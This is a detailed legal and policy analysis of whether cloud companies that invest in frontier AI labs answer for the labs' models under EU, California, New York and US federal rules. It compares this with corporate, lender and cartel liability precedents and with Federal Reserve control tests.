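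Under this rule, a lab can be responsible for a release it opposed. Microsoft reportedly ran the Bing test in India against OpenAI's advice. If Microsoft launched a product with an OpenAI model in the EU despite similar advice, OpenAI would probably be the model's provider unless it had excluded use of the model in the EU. A lab that gives an investor early access to its models therefore has good reason to specify where the investor may use them.

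### California's frontier developers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model by the time of its release. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

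A "large frontier developer" must also publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it considers those assessments when deciding whether to release a model. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

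Suppose a lab with revenue of $200 million belongs to a company with revenue of $10 billion. Because the parent is an affiliate, its revenue makes the lab a large frontier developer. The lab therefore has to publish the framework, but the parent's revenue creates no duties for the parent itself.

Now suppose the same company supplies all the lab's chips but owns only 20% of it and doesn't control it. The two companies aren't affiliates, so the lab doesn't count as large and doesn't need to publish a framework. It could receive billions of dollars from its investor, train a model as powerful as its competitors' and still have only the basic duties until its own revenue passed $500 million.

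According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers amended an earlier draft to add a revenue threshold, then set at $100 million, so that the bill would not overburden startups. Counting affiliates' revenue presumably prevents a rich company from avoiding the extra duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary, but it doesn't address a rich company that funds a small lab without controlling it.

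### What control means in SB 53

SB 53 doesn't define "control". A court might turn to California's Corporations Code, which defines affiliates in much the same words and generally defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. That definition is closer to de facto control in UK merger law than to material influence.

On that reading, Microsoft is probably not an affiliate of OpenAI, because the CMA found no de facto control. Amazon and Google are even less likely to be affiliates of Anthropic, because they have no votes in its board elections. The OpenAI Foundation is almost certainly an affiliate of OpenAI, because it appoints and can remove the company's directors. SB 53 still does not require the Foundation to publish a framework or report an incident.

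Affiliation makes no practical difference for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than thirty times the annual threshold. The definition of affiliation matters most for new labs with rich backers and few customers.

A cloud investor that trains its own frontier models is a frontier developer for those models. Google, for example, has to report incidents involving Gemini but not Anthropic's Claude, because its duty covers "its frontier models". A cloud company probably doesn't become a frontier developer by doing a little fine-tuning on a lab's model, though the text of SB 53 could be clearer. The law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning when measuring a model's compute, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves.

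### What SB 53 could reveal about an investor

SB 53 might still make an investor's role public. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. If a cloud investor sat on a joint board that could block the release, as Microsoft reportedly did with OpenAI, the lab would arguably have to mention the board in its framework. The lab could redact trade secrets, but it would have to explain the redactions as far as it safely could and keep the full text for five years.

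Engineers on loan from an investor could be another source of information, but SB 53 may not protect them. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers. An engineer on loan to the lab still works for the cloud company, so it isn't clear that the law applies if the cloud company dismisses them for reporting a danger at the lab.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's Attorney General enforces the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million. If the lab in the Cloud A example had promised ten weeks of testing in its published framework, cutting the tests would have broken the law, but the maximum penalty would have been about one three-thousandth of the $3 billion the lab received from Cloud A.

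The law might not cover the hospital attack. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In the hospital case, criminals asked the model to write the software and then used it themselves. Even if hundreds of patients died, the lab could argue that the attack was not a critical safety incident and that the lab had no duty to report it.

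### A proposal to regulate compute suppliers

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given compute suppliers duties of their own. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, operators of computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model.

Under SB 1047, a cloud company would have had the same duties towards a lab it had invested in as towards any other lab large enough to train such a model. This would have avoided most of the problems with merger tests, because nobody would have had to decide how much influence the company had, and dropping a board observer or accepting non-voting shares wouldn't have changed its duties. But the cloud company in the hospital case might still not have known whether the lab's model was dangerous, since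 the bill would have ensured that it knew its customer and could stop a training run, without giving it the lab's test results.

### New York and federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It uses the same $500 million threshold and counts affiliates' revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). An investor that doesn't control a lab is therefore in the same position in both states.

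The main difference is who enforces the law. The amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience asking who owns or influences a company. It might use its powers to ask labs which investors have rights over a model's release. The lab would have to answer, but this would not give the investor a duty to supervise the lab.

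By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the duties that states impose remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress replaces them (pre-emption).

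State and federal rules might also work together. New York may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If Congress replaced the state laws, losing them would change little for cloud investors as investors, because those laws give them no duties in that role. The new federal law could give them such duties, or confirm that only the lab is responsible.

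### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act and the two state laws mainly set out what a lab must do before or shortly after something goes wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays for the harm. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by then. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

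The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A manufacturer is a company that develops or makes a product, has one designed or made, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it. Unlike the AI Act's definition of a provider, this definition clearly covers a company that only rebrands a product. A cloud investor that sold a lab's model as its own could be liable as a manufacturer, even if it had no say in how the lab trained or tested the model.

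The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the main manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. Suppose the hospital assistant that the cloud company built on the lab's model recommends a lethal dose. The cloud company is the assistant's manufacturer, and the lab is probably a component manufacturer. If the model caused the mistake, the patient's family could claim the full amount from either company. The lab could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the assistant's design or the cloud company's instructions.

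Resellers can be liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the company that imports the product is liable as well. A cloud company's European subsidiary might count as the importer of an American lab's model, depending on who first supplied it in the EU. A distributor can become liable if an injured person asks it to name either a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier, and it doesn't do so within a month.

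The directive less clearly covers supplying compute. A component can be a physical item, software or a "related service", meaning a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Training compute doesn't fit these categories well, because the lab uses it to make the model and the finished model no longer needs it.

The compute that runs the finished model better fits the definition of a related service, because the assistant can't answer questions without it. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude internet access from related services because the manufacturer doesn't control it. Cloud companies could argue that renting out servers is a similarly general service. An injured person could reply that the lab chose this supplier and designed its service around the supplier's machines, and courts will have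 to settle the point.

Even if running a model counts as a related service, the service itself would have to be defective. A faulty chip might corrupt the model's calculations and change a dose from 5 milligrams to 50, or poor security might let an attacker alter the weights. The cloud company would be liable for defects like these, but not for the lab's release of a badly tested model that ran exactly as designed.

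The directive helps little in the original hospital case. Only individuals can claim compensation, so the hospitals couldn't recover their own losses. The patients' families would have to show that the model is defective because criminals can use it to write destructive software. The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability just because someone else's crime contributed to the harm, but that helps the families only if they first prove the defect.

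For an investor, the most important feature of the directive is that it does not consider ownership. Its phrase "manufacturer's control" refers to control over a product and its updates, not over another company. Other rules, many developed by courts, govern whether a parent company or lender should pay for someone else's conduct.

### The White House accord

Labs and some of their investors have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's lab xAI.

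The accord has four layers of controls, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator independently does the same, and an independent board committee receives their reports.

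The companies later agreed that each would form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

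Three of the six companies (Google, Nvidia and SpaceX) also supply other labs, and Google and Nvidia have invested in them too. But the accord makes each company responsible for "its own technology". Google has promised to have someone audit the controls on its own models, but it hasn't promised to ask for Anthropic's audit before it invests again. Google also sells access to Claude through its cloud, but the accord refers to monitoring "their models", so it probably doesn't require Google to check Claude either.

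Amazon and Microsoft, the other two large cloud investors, haven't made these promises. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed on the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The December deadlines cover only the six signatories. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own promises still apply to the models that Amazon and Microsoft sell, but not to what the two investors do when they build those models into their products.

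*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding". The accord contains no penalties, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. If Congress enacted the steps as worded, the labs would have to use an outside auditor, but their investors would still answer only for the investors' own models.

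The auditors could still make it easier for an investor to supervise a lab. Before deciding whether to provide another $5 billion, an investor could ask for the auditor's report, much as a bank asks for audited accounts before making a loan. The accord doesn't require the investor to ask or the lab to agree, so they would have to put any such requirement in their contract.

The table below shows where each set of rules stood in early December 2026. The last column covers a cloud investor that doesn't control the lab.

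| Rules and status | Company with the main duties | Test of control over a company | What the investor owes for the lab's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties apply; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | The provider, which develops the model or has it developed and markets it | None | Nothing as an investor; a provider's duties if it commissions the model or modifies it enough |
| California SB 53: in force | The frontier developer, which trains the model | Control, undefined; used to count affiliates' revenue | Nothing |
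| New York RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | The frontier developer, which trains the model | Affiliates' revenue counts, as in California | Nothing |
| General US federal law on frontier models: none | None | None | Nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive: products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, component makers, importers and sometimes distributors | None | Nothing as an investor; possibly compensation if it rebrands, imports or builds on the model, or if its compute service is defective |
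| White House accord: voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Each of the six signatories, for its own technology | None | Nothing; Amazon and Microsoft haven't signed |

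## When the law makes one company answer for another's risks

AI safety laws barely apply to cloud investors, but courts and regulators in older fields have often had to decide whether one company should answer for what another did. Their cases have involved a food company whose subsidiary poisoned groundwater, a lender whose borrower left behind hundreds of drums of chemicals, and an investment bank with a stake in a cable maker that joined a cartel. Some rules apply only if the investor used its influence, while others apply even if it just had influence. The rules also differ on whether that influence must be over the activity that caused the harm or can be over the other company's business in general.

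### A chemical plant in Michigan

From 1959 until at least 1968, a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, discharged waste into unlined lagoons. The chemicals seeped into the groundwater and reached two nearby waterways. CPC International, a food company, bought the plant in 1965 through a wholly owned subsidiary, Ott Chemical, and sold it in 1972. CPC spent millions of dollars expanding production, which greatly increased the plant's waste.

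Under the US Superfund law of 1980, anyone who owned or operated a polluted site when the dumping happened is among those who must pay to clean it up. In 1991 a federal trial court decided that CPC had operated the plant because it had chosen Ott's directors and placed its own officials in senior posts there, and another CPC official had helped shape Ott's environmental policy.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998) (Bestfoods was CPC's new name). A parent company is an operator only if it takes part in running the plant itself, not just the subsidiary, and specifically in disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental law. A court can also make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts by "piercing the corporate veil", which means disregarding the legal separation between the two companies because the owner misused it, usually for fraud.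 Owning all the shares isn't enough for either kind of liability.

The trial court had asked how much influence CPC had over the company, roughly as a merger authority would, but the Supreme Court asked how much CPC had to do with the pollution. The same distinction separates influence over a lab's commercial policy from influence over its safety decisions.

The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the trial court could re-examine the role of the CPC official, a lawyer called G.R.D. Williams. He coordinated CPC's pollution programmes and had no post at Ott. In 1966 he advised Ott to put off its engineers' plan for waste treatment. Ott's president later wrote that Williams usually thought "delaying tactics are almost always advisable". Williams also wanted Ott to consult CPC before answering regulators' questions.

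Ott mostly ignored Williams. It gave the engineers' report to the state regulator, approved $375,000 for treatment facilities, and often told him about its dealings with regulators only afterwards. In *Bestfoods v. Aerojet-General Corp* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan therefore cleared CPC. The court also decided that neither advancing Ott more than $5.5 million nor buying chemicals that Ott made to CPC's instructions made CPC an operator of the plant. It contrasted CPC with Kayser-Roth, a parent company that remained liable because it had controlled how its subsidiary used and handled the chemical that caused the pollution.

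If courts applied this rule to the hospital case, the patients' families would have to show that the cloud company's own people directed the testing or release of the model. Supplying money and chips wouldn't count, even if the lab couldn't have built the model without them. A vote on a joint safety board to release the model probably would count. The rule doesn't depend on how many shares the investor owns, so it applies equally to a one-fifth stake and a wholly owned subsidiary.

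The rule is harder to apply to an engineer on loan from the cloud company. US courts presume that a person who holds posts at both a parent and its subsidiary is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's work. That presumption doesn't cover someone who works only for the parent. If an engineer on loan helped shorten the tests, a court would have to decide whose instructions the engineer was following.

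The analogy fails because the Superfund law deals with dangers tied to a place. The cloud company owns and operates the data centre where the model runs. If we treated the data centre as the polluted site, the cloud company would have to pay as its owner, regardless of its influence over the lab. So would a supplier with no stake in the lab. The lab could also have released the same badly tested model from somebody else's data centre. Under a rule for AI, liability would have to depend on who directed the decisions about the model, wherever it ran.

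### Lenders and the capacity to influence

The Superfund law originally protected lenders that held a claim on a site mainly to secure a loan, as long as they didn't participate in managing it. The law didn't specify how much involvement counted as participating.

Fleet Factors, a finance company, had lent money to a cloth-printing business in Georgia and taken its plant as security. The business failed, and in 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and a large amount of asbestos at the plant. The government sued Fleet for the cost of the clean-up. It alleged, among other things, that Fleet had decided when the business shipped goods and laid off workers.

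In May 1990 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a lender could be liable if its part in the borrower's financial management gave it the "capacity to influence" how the borrower treated waste. The lender needed some involvement in the borrower's finances but didn't have to make any decisions about waste, so this was close to a pure capacity test. The court let the case go to trial without deciding whether Fleet, the lender, had to pay. Fleet asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. The U.S. Department of Justice opposed the request in its brief, *Fleet Factors Corp., Petitioner v. The United States of America*, and the Court declined to hear the case.

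Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *Bergsoe Metal*. A public body owned a metal plant on paper as part of the plant's financing. According to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1990), the court held that a creditor isn't liable for having the power to get involved in management if it never uses that power.

The Fleet Factors ruling alarmed lenders because it turned ordinary caution into a legal risk. A careful bank that lent to a chemical company would want the right to inspect the plant and insist on proper waste disposal. Each of those rights could now help prove that the bank had the capacity to influence how the company handled its waste. Sheh, in *Lender Liability and the Corporate Veil*, calls the lenders' position a "Catch-22". A bank could reduce its risk by staying ignorant of how a borrower handled waste, or by not lending to such businesses.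 Many banks became reluctant to lend to these businesses, including small firms that had polluted nothing.

The EPA tried to reassure lenders in 1992 with a regulation that made them liable only if they actually participated in management, but a court struck it down two years later because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable. Congress then changed the law itself through the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act, signed on 30 September 1996. According to EPA guidance, a lender now has to "actually" participate in management or operations to be liable, and the ability to influence them or an unused right to control them is not enough.

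Under the Act's current text, in the U.S. Code's *§ 9601. Definitions*, a lender can inspect a site, put environmental conditions in the loan agreement and require the borrower to clean up without losing its protection from liability. It loses that protection if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or manages the business from day to day. Congress replaced a capacity test with a participation test and also made sure that lenders could monitor their borrowers without becoming liable for them.

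Under a similar rule for AI, a cloud investor could read test results, make its funding conditional on an outside audit and press the lab to fix a dangerous flaw without becoming liable. To hold the investor liable, an injured person would have to show that it had taken over the lab's safety decisions. Investors would therefore have less reason to give up safety rights to avoid a legal duty.

But most cloud investors aren't much like lenders. A bank that lends $10 million at a fixed rate earns the same interest whether the borrower does fairly well or extremely well, so it has little to gain if the borrower takes large risks. A cloud investor's shares can multiply in value, and it sells more compute as the lab grows. Congress protected lenders that held property mainly to secure a loan, and a $33 billion investment in Anthropic's shares is hard to describe that way. Broadcom, which lends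 Anthropic the rent for its equipment at a fixed rate of interest, is more like a lender.

### A lender that traded with its borrower

A Minnesota case from 1981 is closer to a compute-for-equity deal because the lender and the borrower also did business with each other. Cargill, a large grain company, financed a local grain dealer, Warren Grain & Seed, and bought most of its grain. A large part of Cargill's money therefore came back as grain, much as a cloud investor's money comes back as payments for compute. Cargill also had a right of first refusal on Warren's grain, audited its books, and repeatedly told it how to run its business. When Warren collapsed, it owed farmers about $2 million.

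The Minnesota Supreme Court made Cargill pay the farmers. *Creditor Control and Lender Liability* explains that the court found Cargill, the lender, had interfered so much that it had de facto control of the borrower's operations, which made the borrower its agent. A company generally has to honour the deals its agent makes for it. A lender that only vetoes some of its borrower's transactions doesn't become responsible in this way.

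A person suing a cloud investor on this basis would have to show that the investor ran the lab's business largely for its own benefit. Exclusive supply and heavy financing would help, but the published evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic falls well short of showing such control. Both labs have several large backers and sell to customers that compete with those backers, whereas Warren depended on Cargill for nearly everything. The Cargill case also concerned unpaid bills, and a court might not treat injuries from a product the same way.

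### Asbestos, copper and oil in the English courts

English judges have dealt with similar questions through negligence, the law on careless conduct that harms others. An injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm them.

Around 1960, David Chandler loaded bricks for a subsidiary of Cape, an asbestos company. The subsidiary also made asbestos boards at the site, in a building with open sides, and the dust drifted out. By the time Chandler learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis, a lung disease, the subsidiary no longer existed. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that Cape itself had owed him a duty of care.

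The court gave four reasons that might justify such a duty:

- the parent and the subsidiary are in the same business in the relevant respect;
- the parent knows more, or should know more, about health and safety in the industry;
- the parent knows, or should know, that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe; and
- the parent should foresee that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on it to use its knowledge to protect them.

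Cape employed scientific and medical staff who studied the dangers of asbestos for the whole group. It was liable because it failed to give its subsidiary the right advice or ensure that the subsidiary followed it. A company that others rely on for safety can therefore be liable for failing to act.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), villagers in Zambia sued the British company Vedanta over pollution from a copper mine that its subsidiary operated. *Case Comment* (Sheridan, Burgess and Swithinbank, 2019) explains that the UK Supreme Court was deciding whether English courts could hear the claim. The villagers only had to show an arguable case. Lord Briggs said that whether a parent company owes a duty depends on how far it "availed itself of the opportunity" to take over, control, supervise or advise the management of the relevant operations (quoted in White & Case, *Supreme Court finds that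 UK-domiciled parent company may owe duty of care*).

The villagers relied partly on a contract under which Vedanta provided services to the mine, including staff training, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing risk in multinationals*. They also relied on publications in which Vedanta said it took responsibility for environmental standards at its subsidiaries and enforced them through training and monitoring. Lord Briggs thought these publications alone were enough to make the case arguable, as Gowling WLG's *Vedanta Resources plc and another v Lungowe and others* reports. He also treated the four reasons given in *Chandler* as examples, so a claimant doesn't have to satisfy them all. Vedanta and its subsidiary later settled with more than 2,500 villagers, so no court decided whether Vedanta was liable.

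The UK Supreme Court went a little further in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), which concerned oil spills from pipelines in Nigeria. The Court of Appeal had suggested that a parent could never owe a duty just because it had issued policies for its whole group. The Supreme Court disagreed, because such a policy might contain a mistake that harms people when a subsidiary follows it, and it allowed the claims against Shell to continue. It also distinguished between controlling a company and managing part of what the company does. Every parent has enough control over its subsidiaries to get involved in managing them, but a duty depends on whether it actually does so.

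The English test is therefore a participation test, but it counts more kinds of conduct as participation than *Bestfoods* does. Supervising or advising on an activity can create a duty. A claimant must still prove that the parent was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. If a subsidiary ignored its parent's bad advice, as happened with Williams's advice in Michigan, the parent would probably escape liability in England too.

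The test may also apply to investors that aren't parent companies. According to a commentary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the *Vedanta* ruling has implications for companies in a supply chain, because share ownership doesn't determine how much one company supervises another. This reading is reasonable because the judges applied the ordinary rules of negligence and made no special rule for parent companies. A cloud company that invests in a lab but has no votes could owe a duty of care if it advised the lab on testing and the lab relied on the advice.

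Microsoft's 2023 account of its joint safety board with OpenAI is the kind of publication that helped the Zambian villagers. Someone injured by a model the board had reviewed could cite the account to argue that Microsoft had helped manage the model's safety. They would then have to show that the board's review was careless and that a careful one would have prevented the injury.

In *Chandler*, however, Cape knew more about asbestos than the subsidiary that relied on it. A frontier lab usually knows more about its model's dangers than its cloud investor, because it trained and tested the model. The cloud investor knows more about its own data centres. *Chandler* would therefore be a good precedent if thieves stole the weights because the investor had given the lab bad security advice. It would be a weaker one if the harm came from poor testing of the model, unless the investor also trains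 frontier models and the lab relies on its expertise.

The hospital case is also harder because criminals carried out the attack, and English courts are generally slow to hold a company liable for failing to prevent a crime by somebody it doesn't control. The people Cape and the mine allegedly harmed were also easy to identify in advance, because they worked at the site or lived nearby, whereas a frontier model might harm almost anyone.

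### Goldman Sachs and the power cable cartel

When a company joins a cartel, secretly agreeing with competitors to fix prices or share out customers, the European Commission can fine its parent as well, even if the parent knew nothing about it. EU competition law treats the two as a single economic unit if the parent actually exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. EU merger law also uses the test of decisive influence, but there the ability to exercise it is enough.

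It can be difficult to prove how a parent company influenced its subsidiary, so under EU case law the Commission may presume that a parent actually exercised decisive influence if it owns all of the subsidiary's shares. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Akzo Nobel* (2009), a case about a cartel in an animal feed additive. The parent can try to prove that the subsidiary acted independently. Covington's *Parental liability in EU cartel enforcement* (2018) describes this as very difficult in practice, and White & Case's *Institutional investors can face parental liability just like other corporate parents* notes that no parent had ever succeeded.

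Funds run by Goldman Sachs bought the Italian cable maker Prysmian in July 2005. They soon sold some shares, reducing their stake to about 91% and then 84%, but Goldman still controlled all the votes. In May 2007 Prysmian listed on the Milan stock exchange, and the funds' stake fell to about 46% and later to 26%. Throughout this time Prysmian belonged to a cartel of cable makers. In 2014 the European Commission fined Goldman €37.3 million jointly with Prysmian and its subsidiary, although nobody had accused Goldman of taking part in the cartel's meetings.

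Goldman argued that the presumption couldn't apply to an investor with only 84% of the shares. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeal in *The Goldman Sachs Group v Commission* (2021). It explained that the presumption rests on the control that owning all the shares normally brings. An investor that holds all the votes has the same control, so the Commission can presume that the investor used it.

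Goldman's financial interest in Prysmian shows why votes matter. Goldman said it owned only about a third of the funds, and outside investors owned the rest. Before the listing, its interest in Prysmian's profits was therefore roughly 28% to 30% for most of the time. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would have nearly as large an interest in Anthropic, at 23.6%. But Goldman controlled every vote in Prysmian, while Amazon can't vote in Anthropic's board elections.

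After the listing, the Commission could no longer rely on the presumption and needed evidence of actual influence. It pointed to Goldman's power to propose the removal of directors, the monthly reports Goldman received, and its employees' seats on Prysmian's strategy committee. Goldman replied that only three of Prysmian's ten directors were its employees. But two others had past advisory or consultancy ties with Goldman, and the Court accepted that such informal ties can count as evidence of influence. Goldman remained liable for the whole period, including more than a year in which the funds held only about 26% of Prysmian.

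Of these precedents, this one comes closest to using a merger test to decide who is responsible for harm. It falls between a capacity test and a participation test. The parent must have used its influence, but possibly only on budgets, appointments or strategy, and the Commission doesn't have to show that the parent had anything to do with the cartel.

If a safety law copied this rule, a regulator could seldom fine an investor with a 14% non-voting stake. The presumption couldn't apply, because the investor has no votes. The regulator would have to show that the lab mostly followed the investor's instructions instead of deciding its own conduct in the market. Monthly reports and regular meetings could help prove this, but Goldman also had its own people on the board and the power to try to replace the other directors. In 2024 the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.

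The compute contract could count as an economic link between the two companies. But the comparison with Goldman fails here, because much of a cloud investor's influence comes from bargaining with the lab as its supplier. A lab that accepts a poor price because it badly needs chips is still acting as a separate company with its own interests. Goldman influenced Prysmian as an owner and had no such dealings with it in the evidence the Court described.

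### The Federal Reserve's graded test

US banking law uses a capacity test. A company that controls a bank under this test becomes a bank holding company. It must file regular financial reports, hold enough capital and submit to inspections by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It must also act as a "source of strength", which means helping the bank financially if it gets into trouble.

An investor controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. In 1970 Congress added a third test, a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies, because investors could arrange their stakes to fall just below the first two thresholds. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) quotes a court ruling that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank", so an investor can have control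 without getting its way on any particular decision.

For fifty years, investors with between 5% and 25% of the votes found it hard to predict whether they had a controlling influence. The 2020 rule sets out when the Federal Reserve will presume that they do. An investor with a larger share of the votes can do less business with the other company before triggering the presumption. The table shows some of the triggers, and those for a lower band of votes also apply to higher bands.

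| Investor's share of votes | Business with the investor, as a share of the other company's yearly revenue or expenses | Other ties that trigger the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 10% | 10% or more | A quarter of the directors, or a contractual right that significantly restricts major decisions |
| 10% to under 15% | 5% or more | Business on terms that aren't market terms |
| 15% to under 25% | 2% or more | An investor's representative as chair of the board |

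Any one of these ties is enough, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control* (2020) explains. The Federal Reserve also presumes control if the investor holds at least a third of the company's total equity, even if none of its shares carry votes. It reasons that managers pay attention to a large shareholder because they may need more money from it, and because other investors might be alarmed if it sold its shares.

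Several companies and lawyers who commented on the draft thought the percentage thresholds were much too low and would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups. Some wanted the Federal Reserve to drop the percentages and presume control only if an investor threatened to end or change its business with the other company in order to influence it. That would have shifted the test from an investor's capacity to influence the company toward its actual attempts to do so. The Federal Reserve kept the percentages, which it considered reasonable and in line with its past practice.

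It did accept one objection. The draft had also counted business that was important to the investor, even if it hardly mattered to the other company. The final rule leaves such business out, because an investor that depends on a company has a reason to influence it but may not be able to. The same distinction applies to cloud companies whose future sales depend on a lab.

The hospital case has a very different result under this test than under *Bestfoods*. If the cloud company's 20% stake carries votes, a bank regulator would presume control once the company's business with the lab reached 2% of the lab's yearly revenue or expenses, without asking who approved the release. The company supplied most of the compute for training the model, so it would be far above that level.

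Amazon would fall outside the presumption almost entirely because its stake in Anthropic carries no votes. If it did carry votes, the stake of about 14.5% would fall in the middle band, where business worth 5% of Anthropic's expenses is enough to trigger the presumption. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, roughly 16% of its costs at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Without votes, Amazon would have to own a third of Anthropic's equity to trigger the presumption, and it would be well below that even if it converted every note.

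If applied to labs, the Federal Reserve's percentage bands would no longer distinguish between investors with more and less influence. A bank buys from many suppliers, so an investor that accounts for 10% of its expenses is unusual. Compute is such a large part of a lab's costs that almost any major compute supplier with 5% of the votes would be presumed to control the lab, while one with 30% of the equity and no votes usually wouldn't.

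A safety regulator could keep the method and choose other measures. It might compare an investor's share of all equity, voting or not, with its share of the lab's compute. An investor with 5% of the equity might have duties only if it supplied at least half the compute, while one with 10% might have them if it supplied at least a quarter. Cloud A, with 14% of the equity and 60% of the compute, and Cloud B, with 12% and 30%, would both have to ask for the lab's test results, whether or not either had material influence.

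Such a test would avoid some of the problems with merger findings. The Federal Reserve measures business ties using the company's accounts for the previous financial year, so an investor's position can change as the relationship does. It also doesn't have to act within four months of a deal. An investor that receives a preliminary finding of control has 30 days to offer to end the relationship, apply for approval or contest the finding. Besides the percentages, the Federal Reserve can consider whether a supplier is necessary for a company's core functions and would be hard to replace, a description that fits a major compute supplier well.

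But investors avoid bank rules too. Goodwin (2020) notes that formal control proceedings are rare, because investors treat the presumptions as "bright line" rules and arrange their deals to stay within them. A cloud company might stop at 9.9% of a lab's equity for the same reason. Reducing its share of the lab's compute would be harder, because it would lose sales.

Banking differs from AI mainly in what a controller has to provide. A bank in trouble usually needs money, and its controller can supply it. More money doesn't make a dangerous model safe, and it might help the lab train a more powerful one. A cloud investor would instead need to understand the lab's tests well enough to notice a problem. Bank controllers also answer to an authority with its own inspectors and decades of experience. Neither California nor New York has created a comparable authority for a lab's investors.

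A capacity test suits banking law better than pollution law because banking law's duties mostly apply before anything goes wrong. An investor that doesn't want those duties can reduce its stake in the bank or its business with it. But a lender liable for a borrower's pollution under *Fleet Factors* might learn only years later that it had held too much power, when it could no longer do anything about the waste.

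The table below applies each rule to the cloud company in the hospital case.

| Rule | Is unused influence enough? | What the influence must concern | Would the cloud company have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pollution law: *Bestfoods* | No | The polluting activity | Only if its own people directed the testing or release |
| US pollution law for lenders: *Fleet Factors*, until 1996 | Yes, if the lender took part in the borrower's financial management | Waste treatment | Possibly, if it helped manage the lab's finances |
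| US pollution law for lenders: since 1996 | No | Environmental compliance or daily operations | Only if it took over safety decisions or ran the lab |
| English negligence: *Chandler*, *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* | No, but failing to act can count once others rely on the company | The harmful activity | Only if it managed, supervised or advised on safety, and probably not for a crime by strangers |
| EU cartel fines: *Akzo Nobel* and *Goldman Sachs* | No, but the Commission can presume its use from control of all the votes | Conduct in the market generally | Probably not, with a fifth of the shares |
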